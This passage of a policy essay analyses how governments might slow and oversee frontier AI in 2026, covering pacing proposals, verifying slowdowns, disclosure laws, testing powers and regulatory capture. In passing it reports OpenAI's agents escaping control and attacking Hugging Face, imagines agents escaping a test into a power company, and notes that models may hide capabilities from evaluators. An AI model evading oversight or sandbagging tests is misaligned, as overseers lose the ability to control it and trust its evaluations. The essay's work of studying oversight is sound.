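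The first step is weaker than it looks, because Amodei wants the law to cover only frontier companies. That would exempt small start-ups, but not a well-funded newcomer about to catch up, which is the kind of competitor the leaders have most reason to fear. Open-weight developers might suffer more, since they can't promise to control a model after release. The American Conservative points out that Hugging Face used GLM, an open-weight Chinese model, to analyse the July attack because safeguards blocked it from using Anthropic's models. Rules that made such models scarce could leave victims of an attack dependent on the companies whose agents might be attacking them.

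The second step is more convincing over several years than in the near future. Over the next year, Anthropic would still owe most of its computing bills even if it trained nothing. The savings could be large in the longer run. If pacing made the same growth take twice as long, the cost of a frontier training run would rise about 6.5-fold in three years rather than 43-fold.

Defenders can reply that an ordinary cartel raises prices, whereas under this agreement companies could still compete on the price and reliability of the models they already sell. A profit motive also doesn't determine whether a rule is good. DuPont expected to profit from replacing CFCs, and the Montreal Protocol still protected the ozone layer. But that example gives defenders only limited support, because governments negotiated the protocol and DuPont had to accept the result.

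### Guidance instead of an exemption

In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked competition experts from across the political spectrum whether companies that slow down for safety need special protection. Most opposed an exemption, and the most common view was that guidance from the agencies would be enough. A company can already ask the Justice Department for a "business review letter", in which the department states whether it currently intends to challenge a plan. One expert wanted the department to answer promptly.

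Several of the experts feared misuse, and one recalled that industries have often set anti-competitive standards in the name of safety. In 1980, makers of steel pipe for electrical wiring packed a fire-safety association's meeting with 230 recruits to keep a competing plastic product out of the association's code. Another expert worried that if safety could excuse a loss of competition, companies would soon cite other social goals too. One thought the question was misplaced, because developers had shown that their incentives would not keep people safe and the government should regulate them directly. The Chamber, which lobbies for business, didn't name the experts or publish a count, so the exchange is better evidence of their reasons than of how many experts hold each view.

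Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request for an exemption "a ruse". They proposed a structure for safety talks between companies as a stopgap until Washington has better leadership. They also rejected the idea that companies must either get an exemption or stay silent. This position is reasonable given how much companies may already discuss.

Felstead shares some of this caution. He opposes a general exemption for AI companies and wants a narrow mechanism with conditions that prevent companies from using it to hide ordinary collusion. He would prefer a statute requiring companies to stop when a model crosses a specified threshold, but thinks Congress is unlikely to pass one soon. The defenders and their critics therefore agree more about the best solution than about what to do without it.

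### Who should decide

Karpf accepts that commercial pressure makes AI more dangerous, and he believes Amodei is sincere. But when Amodei proposed slowing the race, Anthropic was winning it and preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf therefore expects the company to revise its proposals whenever they get in its way. He concludes that the industry should not shape its own rules, even if its leaders have good intentions. He also cites former FTC head Lina Khan's point that regulators could enforce existing law much more aggressively.

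Karpf's doubts about embedded evaluators rest partly on pay. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. Evaluators who earn far less will want those jobs, and if they earn as much, someone with a stake in Anthropic is probably paying them. Karpf compared the arrangement to that between Enron and Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's misleading accounts before the energy company collapsed in 2001.

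Later events partly support him. The American Conservative reported that Anthropic hired the consultancy Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. METR says it takes no money from AI companies, but some of its funding comes from a foundation whose co-founder works at Anthropic and is married to Anthropic's president. METR did disclose the cuts Anthropic made to METR's report on the company's progress, so it was willing to embarrass the company but had no power to stop it. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, praised the companies for letting evaluators in, but thought the evaluators were not getting the full access of an employee, partly because the companies have trade secrets to protect.

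Amodei moved some way towards his critics on 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He asked for a law that would require risk assessments, testing and embedded evaluators, limit the speed at which AI improves itself, and hold back models whose capabilities outrun their safety. The government could block a training run or a release that posed an unacceptable risk, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. States could pass stricter laws, and companies would remain liable for harm they caused through carelessness. Amodei also wrote that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution. This does not seem to be a request to let the industry police itself, though Karpf could still object that the head of a leading company wrote the first draft.

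Amodei proposes limiting self-improvement with a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a much more capable new model to develop the next one, except for safety work. Anthropic will try a voluntary 14-day version, which Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considered absurdly short. He supposed that there might be six more generations of models between the start of rapid self-improvement and extremely capable AI. Six 14-day waits would total 84 days, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would total 12 to 18 months, close to the extra year or two that Amodei wanted. These totals overstate the delay, because people and older models could keep improving AI during each wait.

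Some critics consider any such limit too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reported that Representative Greg Casar, who has a bill with Bernie Sanders to ban AI that people can't control, dismissed slowing down as insufficient. Amodei had already argued that a pause is neither feasible nor desirable while authoritarian states might develop powerful AI first.

### Checking a slowdown

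An agreement to slow down is worth little if companies or countries can cheat without being detected. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile launchers rather than warheads, largely because they could count silos and submarines by satellite but could not see how many warheads each missile carried.

Satellites can also find a large data centre and help analysts estimate its electricity use, but they can't show whether its chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. Even a perfect count of chips would not measure progress, because developers keep finding ways to do more with the same hardware. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing needed to reach a given level of language-model performance halved about every eight months. If that continued, then after a two-year freeze on the world's computing power, developers could still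 achieve results that would have needed eight times as much computing at the start.

This is one reason to set limits on capability instead, as Amodei prefers. But a rate of progress is hard to measure over short periods. Suppose companies promise to slow the doubling time from four months to eight, and one of them secretly keeps the old pace. After t months, its models can complete tasks 2^(t/8) times as long as the agreement allows, which is only 1.7 times as long after six months. If the measurements at the start and the end can each be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, the apparent growth can be wrong by a factor of four, so an inspector could not be sure of the breach for 16 months. By then the company would be well ahead, and it would probably have withheld its best model from testing.

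Inspectors inside a company can do much better because they can see the schedule of training runs and talk to the staff. This makes embedded evaluators important to the plan despite their modest powers. No comparable inspectors work inside Chinese laboratories, and letting them in would require a government to trust foreigners with some of its most valuable secrets.

### When two countries would keep a bargain

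Imperfect verification can still be useful. Suppose two countries have agreed to slow down, and one that cheats without being caught gains a lead worth g. If it is caught, the agreement collapses, both countries race, and the cheater ends up worse off by l than if it had complied. If q is the chance of being caught, a country expects to gain from cheating when (1 − q)g is greater than ql, so the agreement holds only if q is at least g/(g + l).

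If a government would gain 6 by cheating undetected and lose 10 if caught, a 37.5% chance of detection is enough to deter it. But if each government believes that the first country to build some decisive AI will dominate the other, the gain might be 40, and the chance of detection would have to be 80%. These numbers are invented, but they show why talk of a single winner makes an agreement harder to keep. False alarms can also end an agreement. If there is a 10% chance each year that inspectors wrongly accuse someone, and each accusation ends the agreement, the chance that it lasts ten years is only about 35%.

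The country that is behind also has less reason to keep the agreement, because it preserves its rival's lead. If China would lose only 4 from a return to racing, rather than 10, the chance of catching it cheating would have to be 60% to deter it. Amodei wants China to accept a slowdown while the United States keeps its lead and continues to restrict China's access to chips. Those restrictions may make it safer for American companies to slow down, but they also reduce what China would lose by refusing.

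## What governments can do about speed and concentration

No government can make a rival country slow down, but each can regulate the companies within its reach. The table summarizes whether each proposal for doing so helps political institutions act in time and whether it spreads or concentrates control of AI. It also gives the legal position in December 2026.

| Remedy | Does it help politics act in time? | Does it spread or concentrate control? | Status |
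|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure laws | Yes, because officials learn of dangers sooner | Neither | In force in California, and in New York from January 2027; passed in Illinois |
| Testing with a power to block | Yes, once an agency has the staff | Gives a government a veto over developers | In force in the EU; only proposals in the United States |
| Rules that change without a new law | Yes | Moves power from legislators to officials and private evaluators | Partly in force in the EU; proposed in the United States |
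| Merger control and monopoly cases | No, because cases take years | Spreads it, or stops it from concentrating further | In force |
| Separation and federal charters | Partly | Spreads it among companies, but gives politicians power over them | A framework, not yet a bill |
| Public computing and public models | Slightly, by giving governments their own experts | Spreads it, but below the frontier | Small programmes exist |
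| Sharing profits or ownership | No | Spreads money more than control | Proposals |
| UN panel and dialogue | Slightly, through shared evidence | Neither | Created in 2025 |
| US-China channel | Yes, in an emergency | Neither | Announced in September 2026 |

### Disclosure laws

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its heaviest duties apply to those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, roughly those of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident. They must also report on each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties but requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours. Illinois passed its own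 frontier safety law, SB 315, in 2026.

How much such laws help depends on what counts as an incident. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI had plainly lost control of them, but nobody was hurt. California's law covers loss of control only if it causes death or injury, so OpenAI could have argued that it had nothing to report. The definition proposed in Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (2026) has the same gap. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the leading bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would cover any loss of control and require a report within 72 hours. But the 72 hours would start only when the company had good reason to think something had happened, and OpenAI took a week to find out.

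The penalties are also small, and probably worry the companies less than bad publicity does. California can fine a company up to $1 million per violation, an amount Anthropic earned about every 12 minutes in the first nine months of 2026.

An audit can check whether a disclosure is true. The FRONTIER Act would require a yearly audit of whether each large developer followed its own safety plan. A company could pass by following a weak plan, so the bill would also require the largest developers to hire a licensed evaluator to judge whether the plan is good enough.

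State laws can fail under federal pressure. In February 2026 the White House told Utah's senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to a disclosure bill by Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative. The bill had passed a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Colorado replaced its broad AI law in May with a weaker one based on notices to consumers, while the Justice Department and Musk's xAI were suing over the original.

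### Testing with a power to block

Trump signed an executive order around the start of June 2026 that set up federal reviews of new frontier models, but American developers can still choose whether to let the government test theirs, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

Anthropic's framework, published the same month, would make testing compulsory for developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. These developers would have to test for four dangers: help with biological weapons, hacking, loss of control, and automated research that makes the other three worse. Each would also need an independent evaluator with access to its best models and its unredacted reports within six months of the law's passage.

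Amodei compared this to Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certification of aircraft, but the Anthropic framework is looser. The evaluator would review a risk report that the company publishes every six months, so a model could be on sale for months before any outsider gave a verdict. The framework also offers lawmakers several ways to limit the agency's power to block models. Under one, the agency couldn't act on its own assessment of the danger, so it could do little if a qualified evaluator was too lenient. Under another, the agency would have to win a lawsuit before it could impose a remedy. These limits would slow the agency, but they would also make it harder for an administration to punish a company it disliked.

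OpenAI had published a proposal eight days earlier. The evaluator it proposed could not block a release at all, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026).

The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". It would not require approval before release either. A provisional suspension order could last 45 days. During that time, the developer could ask the Commerce Department for a hearing but could go to court only with a constitutional claim. A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it. Anyone who wilfully broke an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

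The power over internal use is valuable because a company's leaders could otherwise keep a dangerous model for their own use. But one member of the president's cabinet would make the decision, and 45 days is long enough for a competitor to release a new model. The bill would also make this procedure the only way any federal official, including the president, could restrict a model on the grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. That clause would probably not have protected Anthropic from the Department of Defense, because the department gave other reasons for its actions.

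The bill's safety standard is surprisingly permissive because it treats safeguards as adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Read literally, the standard would allow a model with a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage, an expected loss of $10 billion, if its expected benefits were $20 billion. Those benefits may not go to the people who would suffer the damage.

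### Federal floor or federal ceiling

The original FRONTIER Act would have stopped states from adding requirements for risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. Trahan's rewritten version sets a "floor", so it would override only weaker state laws. Lau and colleagues reported that it would also require disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement.

A federal floor suits a fast-moving technology because a state can respond to a new danger without waiting for Congress. But Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) raised the problem that someone has to decide which law is more protective. A state law might require reports within 24 hours but only for incidents that injure someone, which would make it stricter than the bill on timing but weaker on which incidents it covers.

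The industry's main argument for a ceiling is cost. The Computer & Communications Industry Association estimated that overriding state laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. But about $561 billion of that, or about 94%, is extra tax revenue that the association's economist assumes will come from faster adoption of AI, according to Broadband Breakfast.

None of this is law. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that Obernolte hoped for a hearing on the bill in November and a floor vote on a combined package in December. Bills lapse if they have not passed when the current Congress ends in early January, and their sponsors then have to reintroduce them.

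### The European Commission's powers

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer then has to test the model, reduce its risks, secure its parameters and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents from developers, examine their models, and order them to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide revenue in the previous financial year, or €15 million if that is higher.

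A company can grow so fast that a fine based on the previous year's revenue hardly matters. In 2026 the Commission could fine Anthropic at most 3% of its 2025 revenue of $4.59 billion, or about $138 million. Anthropic earned that much in little more than a day in 2026. The limit will be several times higher in 2027, when it will be based on 2026 revenue. Until then, an order to withdraw a model is a much stronger threat than a fine.

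The Commission's powers also allow an authority outside the United States to check American developers. A developer can avoid these powers by withholding its models from Europe, as Meta did with some of its models in 2024, but it then gives up a very large market.

### Rules that change without a new law

Legislators can write a law so that its requirements change without another vote. This matters most for the thresholds that decide which models a law covers. Most laws base these thresholds on computing power because a company can estimate it before training starts. But if the computing needed for a given level of performance halves every eight months, as Epoch AI estimated, then in two years a developer could match a model trained today with 10²⁶ operations by using only 1.25 × 10²⁵. The FRONTIER Act would not cover that later model, because officials could raise the threshold but never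 lower it. The European Commission can adjust its threshold in either direction and can also designate a model that falls below it.

A capability trigger solves part of this problem by applying duties to any model that can do something dangerous, such as complete a simulated attack on a company's network. Anthropic suggested that lawmakers might add one over time. A Republican draft called the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act would have regulators evaluate systems that pass certain thresholds of capability, scale or risk, according to Manatt's *Major Federal AI Developments Signal a Rapidly Shifting Regulatory Landscape*. But developers can't know whether a model meets the trigger until they have trained and tested it, and the model might hide what it can do. A sensible law would require developers to test models trained with more than a set amount of computing power, then base the required safeguards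 on the results.

An expiry date forces legislators to reconsider a law. The June draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years, and its audit and disclosure duties would have expired at the same time unless Congress renewed them, according to *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026). That is fairer than a permanent freeze, but Fiefia, the Utah legislator, objected that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). If the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every four months, it grows 512-fold in three years. An expiry date can also end a useful law when legislators are deadlocked. Congress banned many semi-automatic weapons for ten years in 1994 and did not renew the ban when it expired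 in 2004.

The most ambitious idea is for governments to license private regulators. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed "regulatory markets" in which a government sets the result it wants, such as a maximum level of risk, and licenses private firms to achieve it. Every developer must hire one of these firms. The firms compete to find cheaper and better methods, and they can update their tests far faster than a legislature can amend a law.

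The FRONTIER Act would work roughly this way for the largest developers. Evaluators would have to show how their methods will keep up with the technology, and would lose their licences if those methods became obsolete. However, the first report could take two years to arrive. Officials would have 180 days to write the rules, developers would then have up to a year from the first licence to hire an evaluator, and the report could take another six months.

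Private regulators also have a reason to please the companies that choose and pay them. Before the 2008 financial crisis, issuers of mortgage securities paid the agencies that rated them, and the agencies gave top ratings to many bad securities. The best evidence on how to prevent this comes from an experiment with environmental auditors in Gujarat, India, by the economist Esther Duflo and colleagues. They assigned some auditors to factories at random, paid them from a common fund and rechecked part of their work. Those auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories they inspected then polluted less. Anthropic proposed a common fund and random assignment as options, whereas the FRONTIER Act would let developers choose evaluators, subject to rules on conflicts of interest.

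Even a public regulator can leave too much to the company it regulates. The FAA let Boeing employees do much of the safety certification of the 737 MAX, and 346 people died in two crashes in 2018 and 2019.

Liability is another way to adapt, because courts can apply an existing standard of care to a new kind of accident. Crowell & Moring listed two bills, one from a Republican and a Democratic senator, that would let victims of hacking by AI agents sue the agents' developers or operators. The threat of lawsuits works well to deter damage that a company can afford to pay for, but it does much less to deter a disaster whose damages would far exceed what the company could pay.

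All these methods except liability need officials with authority to update rules or license evaluators. *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation* (Lennett, 2026) reports that the White House published a legislative framework in March 2026 that opposed creating any new federal body to regulate AI broadly.

### Competition law

Competition authorities can already stop a dominant company from buying a challenger or sue it for abusing its position, but these cases are slow. The Federal Trade Commission sued Meta in December 2020 over its purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp. In November 2025 the judge ruled for Meta, largely because TikTok had become a strong competitor in the meantime. AI changes so fast that a five-year case could easily end after the monopoly had disappeared or become unbeatable.

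A slow antitrust case can still affect a new market. The Justice Department sued Google over its search monopoly in October 2020, two years before ChatGPT appeared. When the judge decided on remedies in September 2025, he banned exclusive contracts for distributing Google's Gemini app as well as its search engine, so competing AI companies can still try to reach users through the same distributors. He also refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser, partly because AI companies had begun to compete with search.

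Legislators could instead open markets in advance. Senator Mark Warner's proposed AI AGENT Act would let start-ups' agents connect securely to large online platforms (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026). It would also require an agent with access to someone's email and credit cards to act in that person's interest. The act would help small companies compete with the built-in agents of Google or Amazon. But a start-up's agent would probably run on a frontier company's model, so the act would spread control of applications more than control of models.

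### Separation and charters

Representative Pramila Jayapal's National AI Charter framework would let a company own AI infrastructure or AI systems, but not both, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). AI companies also couldn't run search engines or social networks, and the framework would ban exclusive bundles and shareholdings between companies. Saxena (2026) reported in *Rep. Jayapal Proposes Glass Steagall-Style Split Between AI Infrastructure and Systems* that Jayapal said Amazon Web Services would have to keep either its cloud business or its AI systems and sell the other.

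Governments can use the Glass-Steagall Act of 1933 as a model. It made American banks choose between taking deposits and dealing in most securities. J.P. Morgan kept its deposit business, and several of its partners left to found Morgan Stanley. Congress repealed the main restrictions in 1999.

Separation would remove a conflict of interest, since Google and Amazon sell computing power to developers that compete with their own models. But it would also forbid the investments that helped make Anthropic a serious rival to both companies, so the next challenger would have to raise billions elsewhere. The rule would not affect the near-monopolies in chip design and manufacture, because a company that makes only chips already complies.

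The framework would also require every AI company to hold a federal charter, as national banks do. The charter's conditions include federal testing of high-risk systems before release, a union representative on the board, and a shutdown mechanism that federal inspectors could trigger. The Office of Rep. Pramila Jayapal argued in *Jayapal Introduces Legislative Framework Establishing National Charter System to Rein in AI* (2026) that AI can do harm too quickly for enforcement after the fact, and that fines don't repair the damage. That argument is strong for a model that could help someone start an epidemic.

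The proposal's weak point is its approval process. A new federal authority would charter companies worth less than $1 billion, but Congress would have to approve larger ones and review them every ten years. Congress has not yet passed a general law on frontier AI, so it would probably struggle to judge dozens of companies. American state legislatures once voted on each bank charter, and politicians often gave charters to their allies. New York ended the practice in 1838 by letting anyone who met fixed conditions open a bank. A similar rule for large AI companies would be faster and harder to abuse.

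### Public computing and public models

A government can also pay for computing and let people outside the large companies use it. The United States has done this for researchers through a small pilot programme since 2024. California's SB 53 set up a group to design a public computing cluster called CalCompute, but the state has yet to fund it. In 2025 the European Commission announced a €20 billion plan for up to five "gigafactories", each with about 100,000 advanced AI chips. Anthropic alone has to pay about three times that €20 billion within a year, nearly all of it for computing.

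Switzerland has gone further and built a public model. Two federal universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus in September 2025, with its parameters, training data and methods open to inspection. Its larger version has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens of text. By the usual rule of thumb, that training took about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, about a sixteenth of the threshold in the FRONTIER Act.

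Apertus could still be good enough to translate official letters or help a citizens' assembly, and a government that runs such a model doesn't need a company's permission. Building one also trains experts who can later question the companies. But public models of this size can't end the frontier companies' dominance in the hardest tasks. A public model at the frontier could, but it would cost many billions a year and carry some of the dangers of a single public project.

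### Sharing profits or ownership

If AI makes a few companies extremely rich, governments could share out the money. Amodei suggested that a permanent fall in the demand for workers might require a universal basic income, which governments could pay for by taxing AI companies or raising capital gains tax. He also mentioned universal capital accounts, which would give every citizen a stake in investments. Jayapal's framework would tax certain uses of personal data and pay the proceeds to Americans as "AI Bonds". Alaska has shared oil money with its residents in a similar way since 1982, and its fund paid each eligible resident $1,000 in 2025.

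Profit sharing is mainly a plan for a much larger AI industry than today's. Anthropic's entire revenue in the first nine months of 2026, before costs, would come to about $97 per American. One version of profit sharing is the "windfall clause", a company's promise to give away a rising share of its profits if they ever reach an extraordinary level, such as 1% of world output. A company gives up little by making this promise while such profits seem remote, so the promise is easier to obtain but also easier to withdraw later. OpenAI's cap on investors' returns had a similar purpose, and the company removed it in 2025.

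Shared ownership does not necessarily bring shared control. If a public fund bought a fifth of Anthropic's ordinary shares, citizens would be entitled to a fifth of any dividends paid on ordinary shares, but the founders could still outvote the fund on most matters.

### International bodies and talks

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts to summarise the evidence on AI every year, and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance where governments can discuss it. The United States voted against the panel's membership in February 2026. Neither body can make binding rules. A trusted summary could help small countries that can't afford their own experts, and an annual report is quick by UN standards. But newer models will probably make much of each report out of date before the next one appears.

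The United States and China have agreed to talk directly about AI, though neither has promised to slow down. On 25 September 2026, after Trump met the Chinese leader Xi Jinping, Washington announced a channel for discussing AI incidents and regular talks on advanced AI, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*.

The channel could still prevent a disaster. If agents escaped from a test in California and broke into a Chinese power company, Chinese officials might take it for a deliberate attack unless someone in Washington could quickly explain. But American officials can only pass on what they know, so the channel will work much better if companies have to monitor their agents and report a loss of control at once.

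Amodei wants democracies to form a coalition that coordinates safety rules, shares advanced chips among its members and denies them to adversaries. Common rules would let regulators learn from one another and spare companies conflicting demands. But the coalition would make control of AI more concentrated internationally, because it would decide which countries could get the chips. Amodei hopes that every country will eventually join.

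### Who gains from rules that companies support

The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries usually obtain regulation and shape it for their own benefit, because a few companies may gain a great deal from a rule while millions of people each lose very little. If a rule raises the profits of five companies by $100 million each and costs 100 million customers $5 each, the companies will hire lobbyists and the customers won't read about it. Stigler expected companies to seek subsidies, barriers against new competitors, limits on substitute products and help with fixing prices.

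He tested the theory on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Railways wanted low limits because trucks competed with them, mainly on short routes. Limits did tend to be lower in states where railways carried goods over shorter distances, and higher where more farmers had trucks.

If Stigler's theory applies to AI, the rules that companies support should hurt newcomers more than the leaders. Compliance costs can have that effect because much of the work is the same for a company of any size. Suppose evaluations and reports cost $50 million a year. That is about 0.1% of revenue for a company that takes in $40 billion a year, but 10% for one that takes in $500 million. Europe's privacy law, which has no general exemption for small companies, shows that rules can hurt small companies more. Garrett Johnson and colleagues found that in the week after enforcement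 began in 2018, websites used 15% fewer outside technology suppliers for visitors from the EU. They were more likely to drop small suppliers, so concentration among suppliers rose by 17%.

The usual reply is that frontier AI laws apply only to the largest developers, so they burden established companies most. A company with 20 employees that builds a medical application on someone else's model, for example, has no duties under SB 53 or the FRONTIER Act. How much a law burdens a well-funded challenger depends on how it measures size. A laboratory might spend $1.2 billion a year on research and train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations before earning anything. The Anthropic framework would cover it fully because of its spending. Under the FRONTIER Act, it would have only the basic duties of reporting on its models and on incidents. The full duties of a large developer begin only when a company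 has also earned more than $50 million over three years, and those of a very large developer begin at $5 billion.

Anthropic's version is harder on challengers, as Stigler would predict. But it also has a safety justification, since a model can be dangerous even if its developer has no customers. The framework would also set up channels for developers to warn officials and one another about distillation, which would protect both safeguards and Anthropic's revenue.

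Other evidence fits the theory less well. If these rules clearly benefited the leading companies, the whole industry should want them, but OpenAI's president and other investors have funded a campaign against state regulation. An industry that had captured its regulator would normally ask Congress to take away states' powers to regulate it and to give companies immunity from lawsuits if they obey federal rules. Anthropic opposes that immunity and wants states to keep their powers unless Congress passes a strong law.

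Regulatory capture may be easier to see in which rules pass. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), compared state and foreign AI rules up to June 2026. Modest American state bills that mirrored what companies already did became law, while the strictest ones failed. That may reflect lobbying or caution about untried rules, and the pattern alone can't show which.

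Governments can design testing rules that reduce the leaders' advantage without exempting dangerous newcomers. If a common fund paid all the evaluators and each developer contributed in proportion to its revenue, a newcomer with 1% of the industry's revenue would pay 1% of the cost and face the same tests as everyone else.
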